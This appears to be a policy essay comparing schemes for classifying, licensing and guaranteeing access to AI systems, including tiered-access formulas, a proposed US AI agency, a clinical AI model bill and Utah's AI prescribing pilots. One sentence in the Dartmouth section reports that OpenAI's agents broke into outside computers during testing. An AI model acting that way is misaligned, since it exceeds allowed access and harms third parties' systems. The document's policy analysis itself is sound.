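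After the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development in September, four subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. They argued that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. If the subscribers won, the ruling would forbid an agreement between competitors, but each company could still decide alone to withhold a model.

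None of the state frontier laws fills this gap, because they impose safety duties owed to the state and the public. A right-to-compute law like Montana's binds only state and local government. The Center for American Progress wants anyone challenging a restriction to have access to the courts, which would help Legion sue but would not keep its software running in the meantime.

Users would gain more from rules on how officials restrict a model than from a right to sue afterwards. A law could require a few days' notice unless an attack was under way, and end the restriction after, say, two weeks unless a judge extended it. It could also let officials order a narrower fix first. Anthropic trained a classifier against the Amazon method in under three weeks. Meanwhile, the company might have blocked all cybersecurity requests while other users kept using Fable.

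An access guarantee like the one Frazier and others propose would have done little in this case. Opus 4.8 stayed online throughout, so a right to some capable AI would still have been met. Such a right is probably enough for most chatbot users, but it would not have helped Legion much, because Legion had built its product on the model that became unavailable.

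## Schemes that combine risk classes, licences and access

Three American designs from 2026, by a pair of researchers, a team of students and a think tank, each cover classification, approval and access. Utah has let AI systems prescribe drugs to patients under temporary permissions. All four schemes limit risky systems, but none requires anyone to supply harmless ones.

### Three tiers of access

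*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, by Chai K. Toh and Vasu Raj Jain of the SAFE AI Foundation, separates decisions about how capable a system may become from decisions about who may obtain it. Its main principle is that access should narrow as capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase.

| Tier | Intended for | Conditions of access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI for Learning | Students, teachers and the public | None, and users may stay anonymous | Open |
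| 2: AI for Exploration | Researchers, developers and businesses | Registration, identity checks and usage terms that tighten with capability | Open or gated |
| 3: Full-Scale Frontier AI | Vetted organisations and purposes | Full logging, and the operator can withdraw access | Not public |

A regulator would rate each system on four axes:

- **Capability:** training compute, benchmark scores and tests for dangerous abilities. High compute can move a system up a tier, but low compute doesn't prove that it belongs in a low one.
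- **Autonomy:** a scale from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment. Level 3 means acting for long periods with delegated authority. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3.
- **Domain consequence:** whether the system works in a field such as biological design, critical infrastructure, defence, aviation or financial markets.
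- **Usage and safety:** the declared purpose, test results and any history of incidents.

Each axis points to a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest one decides:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

A developer therefore can't get a frontier model into Tier 1 by calling it educational. But each extra axis adds another chance to over-classify. If each of the four axes wrongly raised 10% of harmless systems, and the errors were independent, at least one axis would raise 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, of them. Real errors would overlap, so the figure would be lower, but each axis would still have to be more accurate than a single test to keep the overall error rate the same.

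The second formula limits access. X is the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone can download the system anonymously), and B is the most that the regulator allows:

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

B cannot rise as capability, autonomy or domain consequence increases, and it cannot fall as evidence of safety improves. It reaches zero at a maximum capability, C_max, and Toh and Jain think nobody should build a system above that level.

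To find B, the regulator would estimate the expected harm at each breadth of access and choose the widest access that keeps harm within a tolerance, R_max. Suppose harm is proportional to breadth of access, the tolerance is 4 units, and full public access would cause 2 units of harm from the reading tutor, 8 from the ranking tool and 200 from the flaw-finder. B would then be 1 for the tutor, 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 for the ranking tool and 4 ÷ 200 = 0.02 for the flaw-finder. The last figure is a point near the closed end of the scale, perhaps access for a few vetted organisations, rather than permission for 2% of people to use it.

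These numbers are invented, because Toh and Jain give no values for R_max or for the harm curves. Their formula depends on a definition of acceptable risk that they don't supply. Their S is also awkward, since it combines a system's purpose with the evidence that it is safe. Two separate variables would work better, because a well-tested defence system and an untested school tutor could get the same S, although the first needs tight access and the second needs more testing.

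### The three products under this model

| Axis | Reading tutor | Ranking tool | Flaw-finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 on a small model, 3 on a frontier model | 1 | 3 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| Domain consequence | 1 | 1 | Up to 3, depending on the software it examines |
| Usage and safety | 1 | 2 | At least 2 |
| **Result** | **1 or 3** | **2** | **3** |

The flaw-finder's capability alone puts it in Tier 3. The tutor's tier depends on what the regulator tests. If the regulator tests the underlying frontier model, a child practising reading would need access through a vetted organisation. If it tests the finished product, which only accepts recordings of a child reading aloud, the tutor could stay in Tier 1. Testing the finished product is more sensible as long as the publisher hosts the model and pupils can't get around the restriction.

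The ranking tool is the worst fit for Toh and Jain's tiers. Hiring is not among the high-consequence domains they name, so the tool reaches Tier 2 only because they place business automation there. Employers would have to register, and their use of the tool would be recorded. Applicants would gain little, since Tier 2 requires neither a bias test nor an explanation of a rejection.

### Adding a minimum

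The condition X ≤ B sets only an upper limit, so it holds even when X is zero, and the publisher of an AI tutor can shut it down without breaking any rule. Toh and Jain expect educational AI to remain fully open, but their model doesn't require anyone to build it, host it or keep it affordable.

A guarantee needs a floor, F, as well as a limit:

F ≤ X ≤ B

When F is zero, the law only restricts access, but any higher F means someone also has to supply the system. The two rules are compatible only if F ≤ B, because otherwise any access wide enough to meet the guarantee is too wide to be safe.

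| System and promise | F | B | Lawful access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading tutor, promised to everyone | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Ranking tool, no promise | 0 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Flaw-finder, promised to everyone | 0.8 | 0.02 | None |

Legislators could resolve the last case by dropping the guarantee. Alternatively, the developer could offer a second version with the dangerous abilities blocked, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos, and the guarantee could cover only that version.

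B can also differ between groups. It may be very low for the public and much higher for hospital security teams that have passed checks, so a law could safely guarantee those teams access to the flaw-finder. Differential access already gives defenders priority, but the developer chooses which defenders get it. With a floor, a hospital that met the published conditions could demand access.

A promise of a token allowance, like Frazier's, is easier to keep than a promise of one named tutor, because the allowance requires only one suitable model with B at or above F.

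The scale does not cover price, language or equipment, so a statute would have to specify a supplier, a price and a quality standard as well as a value for F.

### A federal agency for deployment

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by Verma, Salha and other student fellows at Dartmouth College, proposes a US Agency for Artificial Intelligence. Companies could develop AI without permission but would need a certificate before releasing it or using it in the real world.

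The tiers depend mostly on how a system is used. Tier 1 contains chatbots, writing assistants and similar tools, which would have to disclose that they are AI, explain their limits and let users report harm. Tier 2 contains systems that affect people's opportunities, such as hiring and credit tools. These would also need bias tests, a yearly independent audit, human oversight of final decisions and a way for affected people to get an explanation or appeal. Tier 3 contains systems used in medical treatment, policing, border enforcement and weapons, which would also need approval from a board of experts from fields including engineering, medicine, law and ethics.

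This scheme handles the ranking tool much better than Toh and Jain's model does, because its duties protect applicants, but it handles the flaw-finder worse. A program sold for repairing code resembles a Tier 1 productivity assistant, and the students include no capability test that would move it to a higher tier. An official could still put it in Tier 3, because the students' criteria include the severity of possible harm, but its developer could not predict that decision.

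The proposal is also inconsistent about which AI systems the board reviews. In one place the board evaluates all of them before certification, and in another it reviews only Tier 3. If the board must evaluate every system, a harmless product like the tutor would wait in the same queue as a surgical system.

The students' scheme doesn't require a licence for research and development, but this means certification doesn't cover harm that occurs before release. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into outside computers during testing. The students would let the agency suspend, recall or prohibit even Tier 1 systems, but they include no duty to supply one.

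### A licence for clinical AI

*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures from the Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank. It would treat an AI service that performs clinical work as a new kind of healthcare provider. Whether the service needs a licence would depend on the combination of its autonomy and the patient's condition.

| Patient's condition | AI gives information | AI suggests options | AI acts under supervision | AI acts alone |
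|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt unless it orders drugs, tests or devices | Licence |
| Chronic or non-critical | Exempt | Exempt | Licence | Licence |
| Critical or time-sensitive | Exempt | Licence if it replaces a clinician's judgement | Licence | Licence |

The bill exempts a chatbot that only gives facts about heart attacks. If the highest axis decided the class, the critical condition alone would put the chatbot in the top class. The exemption avoids much over-classification, but it makes a system's class depend heavily on whether its output counts as information or advice. Information can still lead to harm without any advice, for example if a man with chest pain reads that indigestion is a common cause and stays at home.

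Each licence also has a base class. Class A covers services that rely on state authority over medicine, Class B covers FDA-cleared products, and Class C covers coaching, therapy and monitoring that make no diagnosis. The Cicero Institute compares these classes with the FDA's device classes, but they mostly record a service's legal basis, while the table above gives the measure of risk.

Most licensees would spend at least two years under a provisional licence, during which the regulator could limit the number of patients, the places served and the conditions treated. The regulator would have 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 120 if an ethics review were needed. If the regulator missed the deadline, an applicant that swore it met the minimum requirements would get a provisional licence for up to 90 days. The licence would therefore work more like registration when the regulator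 is slow, since a company could go ahead without a decision.

The bill also presumes that clinical AI is authorised unless officials identify a specific risk backed by data, and any restriction must be no more burdensome than that risk requires. The regulator must therefore justify a refusal, whereas Malgieri and Pasquale would make the provider justify high-risk AI before using it. A full licence still requires the provider to show that the AI performs at least as well as a careful human clinician.

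Patients could use a service despite the regulator's caps if they live in areas short of health workers, have severe or terminal illnesses, or can't see a suitable clinician in time. This exemption raises B for those patients and leaves F at zero, because the provider may serve them but doesn't have to. It could also defeat the purpose of a cap. If a third of a state's patients qualified, a limit of 500 would hardly slow the service's growth, and many of those admitted would be the people a mistake could hurt most. Patients would also need a physician's referral or attestation, which is hard to get for someone who can't find a physician.

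AFT's *Healthcare workers warn*, an article on a union's website, reports that nurses and physicians fear the licence would weaken patient protections and the human relationships in care. Others would license clinical AI nationally. Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade* describes one proposal for an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the federal health department. Cicero's Class A assumes that an AI service can lawfully operate without FDA clearance, but a state can't settle that question by calling the software a provider. A national office would avoid this weakness.

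### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah can temporarily relax a state rule for one company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that an agreement lasts up to 12 months, with at most two one-year extensions, and that the agency responsible for the rule must also sign. The office says participants receive no licence, but the agreement functions as one because it permits something that state rules would otherwise forbid.

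On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began using AI to write new prescriptions for acne. Adults in Utah pay $4.99 for a subscription and upload photos of their faces, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The AI can choose only creams and gels from an approved list, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must turn away or refer minors, people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne.

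| Stage | Patients | When physicians review prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Before the pharmacy receives them |
| 2 | About 500 more | After the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Later patients | Afterwards, and only a sample |

Accounts of the review process differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. The state office describes weekly reviews followed by monthly samples of at least 10%, and says two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage.

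To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and exclude every case that it should. Agreement with physicians does not measure whether patients get better. Small samples can also miss rare harms. If none of 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If none of 600 does, the upper bound falls to about 0.5%, which may be low enough for acne cream but would not be for a heart drug.

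The office has already tightened an earlier pilot, in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Originally, physicians could stop checking each renewal in advance after 250 prescriptions in total. If 240 of those had been for blood pressure, the AI could have begun renewing another kind of drug on its own after physicians had checked only ten renewals for it. Now physicians must check 250 renewals for each group of medicines. The office also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

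Under Toh and Jain's model, an AI with standing authority to issue prescriptions would probably reach autonomy level 3, which could put an acne app in the same tier as the flaw-finder. Utah lets any eligible adult use the app but restricts what it can do. This approach is usually better when a regulator can list every action a system can take, because the public gets wide access and a mistake can do only limited harm. It wouldn't work for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all its possible outputs.

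The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also limits the permission to the service in Nolla's plan and forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical harm in its user terms. Nolla must obtain any federal permission itself. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves open whether the software is a medical device that needs FDA review. The agreement doesn't entitle patients to the service, and the state can end the agreement at any time.

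### When a system moves to a higher class

Suppose a state has promised a free reading tutor to every school, and new tests show that the tutor sometimes gives children dangerous advice. The regulator cuts B from 1 to 0.3, which is below the promised floor of 0.8. Officials must then either break the promise or leave an unsafe product in classrooms.

Utah's rules allow a service to keep running after a severe adverse event. The company must alert the state within 24 hours, the AI stops prescribing on its own, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. This makes the service safer without narrowing access, but it requires spare staff. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a week and physicians check 10%, a return to full review immediately raises their weekly work from 100 cases to 1,000. A regulator should therefore require reserve capacity before it allows lighter checks. In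 schools, the equivalent would be for teachers to approve the AI tutor's replies until the publisher fixed the tutor, which is realistic for one class but not for a whole country.

When a system has to stop altogether, Cicero's bill requires a wind-down plan. The provider must transfer patient data to a named custodian within 72 hours and keep insurance in place for later claims. This protects records and compensation, but it doesn't ensure that the patient has another clinician. Verma and colleagues would allow recalls but don't describe any transition. A guarantee should name a substitute in advance, so that pupils' progress records can be transferred and lessons can continue.

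### When low-risk parts form a risky whole

A school could feed the reading tutor's scores into a program that predicts exam results, and feed those predictions into a timetable program that fills advanced classes from any ranked list. Each program might belong in Tier 1, but together they would decide which children take advanced classes with no teacher involved in the decision. The combined system can therefore belong in a higher tier than any of its parts.

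Toh and Jain also count agents built on a model as systems, so the combination should get its own tier. But someone has to notice the combination first, and Tier 1 users may stay anonymous. Officials can't test every combination beforehand, since 20 tools can form 1,140 sets of three. Under the EU's more practical rule, whoever gives a system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. Here that would be the school, which knows what it has connected, though a small school may not know that the law now treats it as a provider.

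Regulators can also require a check at the point where a system's output takes effect. Whatever software Nolla adds, its AI may still prescribe only the listed drugs, and a pharmacist checks its prescriptions before patients receive them. A school could require a teacher to approve every class placement. This doesn't help with cyberattacks, because nobody in a comparable role can check an attack before it reaches the target.

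### Copies that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, X stays at 1, and other people can remove the model's safeguards or build it into something more dangerous. Tests of the original model don't cover these altered versions. The developer therefore needs B to be 1 on the day of release and to stay at 1 afterwards.

This condition is hard to meet. If new evidence had a 5% chance of lowering the limit each year, the limit would have a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of staying at 1 for five years. More than one release in five would therefore prove to be a mistake that nobody could reverse.

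The same permanence is an advantage for an access guarantee. A school with its own copy of the tutor can keep using it after the publisher raises the price or goes bankrupt. For a small model, this benefit outweighs the risk because even an altered copy can do little harm. Toh and Jain favour open weights in Tier 1 for that reason.

Under the scheme's safety rule, a system whose safeguards testers can remove should get the narrowest access in its tier, or move up a tier until the developer supplies better evidence. Taken literally, the rule could apply to many of the small open models that Tier 1 exists for. It makes sense only above Tier 1, where safety depends on the safeguards rather than on the model's limited abilities.

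Toh and Jain concede that weights leak and that developers in some countries will publish frontier models regardless. Once people can download a model that finds flaws as well as the hosted one, tight limits on the hosted model mostly hold back defenders who obey them. A regulator should then consider raising B for the hosted model.

### One body with two jobs

Utah's AI office has a mandate to protect the public and to foster innovation. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic pilot, the office's first for prescribing, only after launch. The board argued that every prescription renewal needs a clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and asked the state to suspend the programme immediately.

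The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) replied that other medical professionals had reviewed the plan, that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that the board's role was advisory. It also denied promoting any company. That doesn't fully answer the concern, because an office that favours no company can still want its pilots to succeed. The other agency that signed the agreement belongs to the same department, so its signature is a weak outside check.

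The state still had a reasonable case for continuing while physicians approved everything, and the process has improved. A working group from the medical board now sees proposals before they are approved, and independent evaluators will vet new ones.

Physicians may be biased towards restricting clinical AI, since it could take over some of their paid work. Cicero's bill tries to stop them from blocking competitors. Only four members of a nine-member board must be health professionals, and a new rule that materially restricts clinical AI would need six votes. Any four members could therefore block a safety restriction, while loosening a rule would need no such majority, so the bill builds in a bias against restriction. The governor could also dismiss any member without cause.

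A body that only restricts access would instead have a reason to set B too low. Under Toh and Jain's model, people would blame it for a disaster, but few would notice if it kept a useful AI tutor out of schools.

A better arrangement would have a safety body set the limit B from evidence of harm, and an access body set F, pay for access and find suppliers. If they disagreed, F could end up above B. The law should then give precedence to the safety body's decision, because a delay in access is usually easier to repair than a serious injury. But the safety body should have to publish its reasons and review B by a fixed date, and the access body should have to offer people a safer substitute in the meantime.
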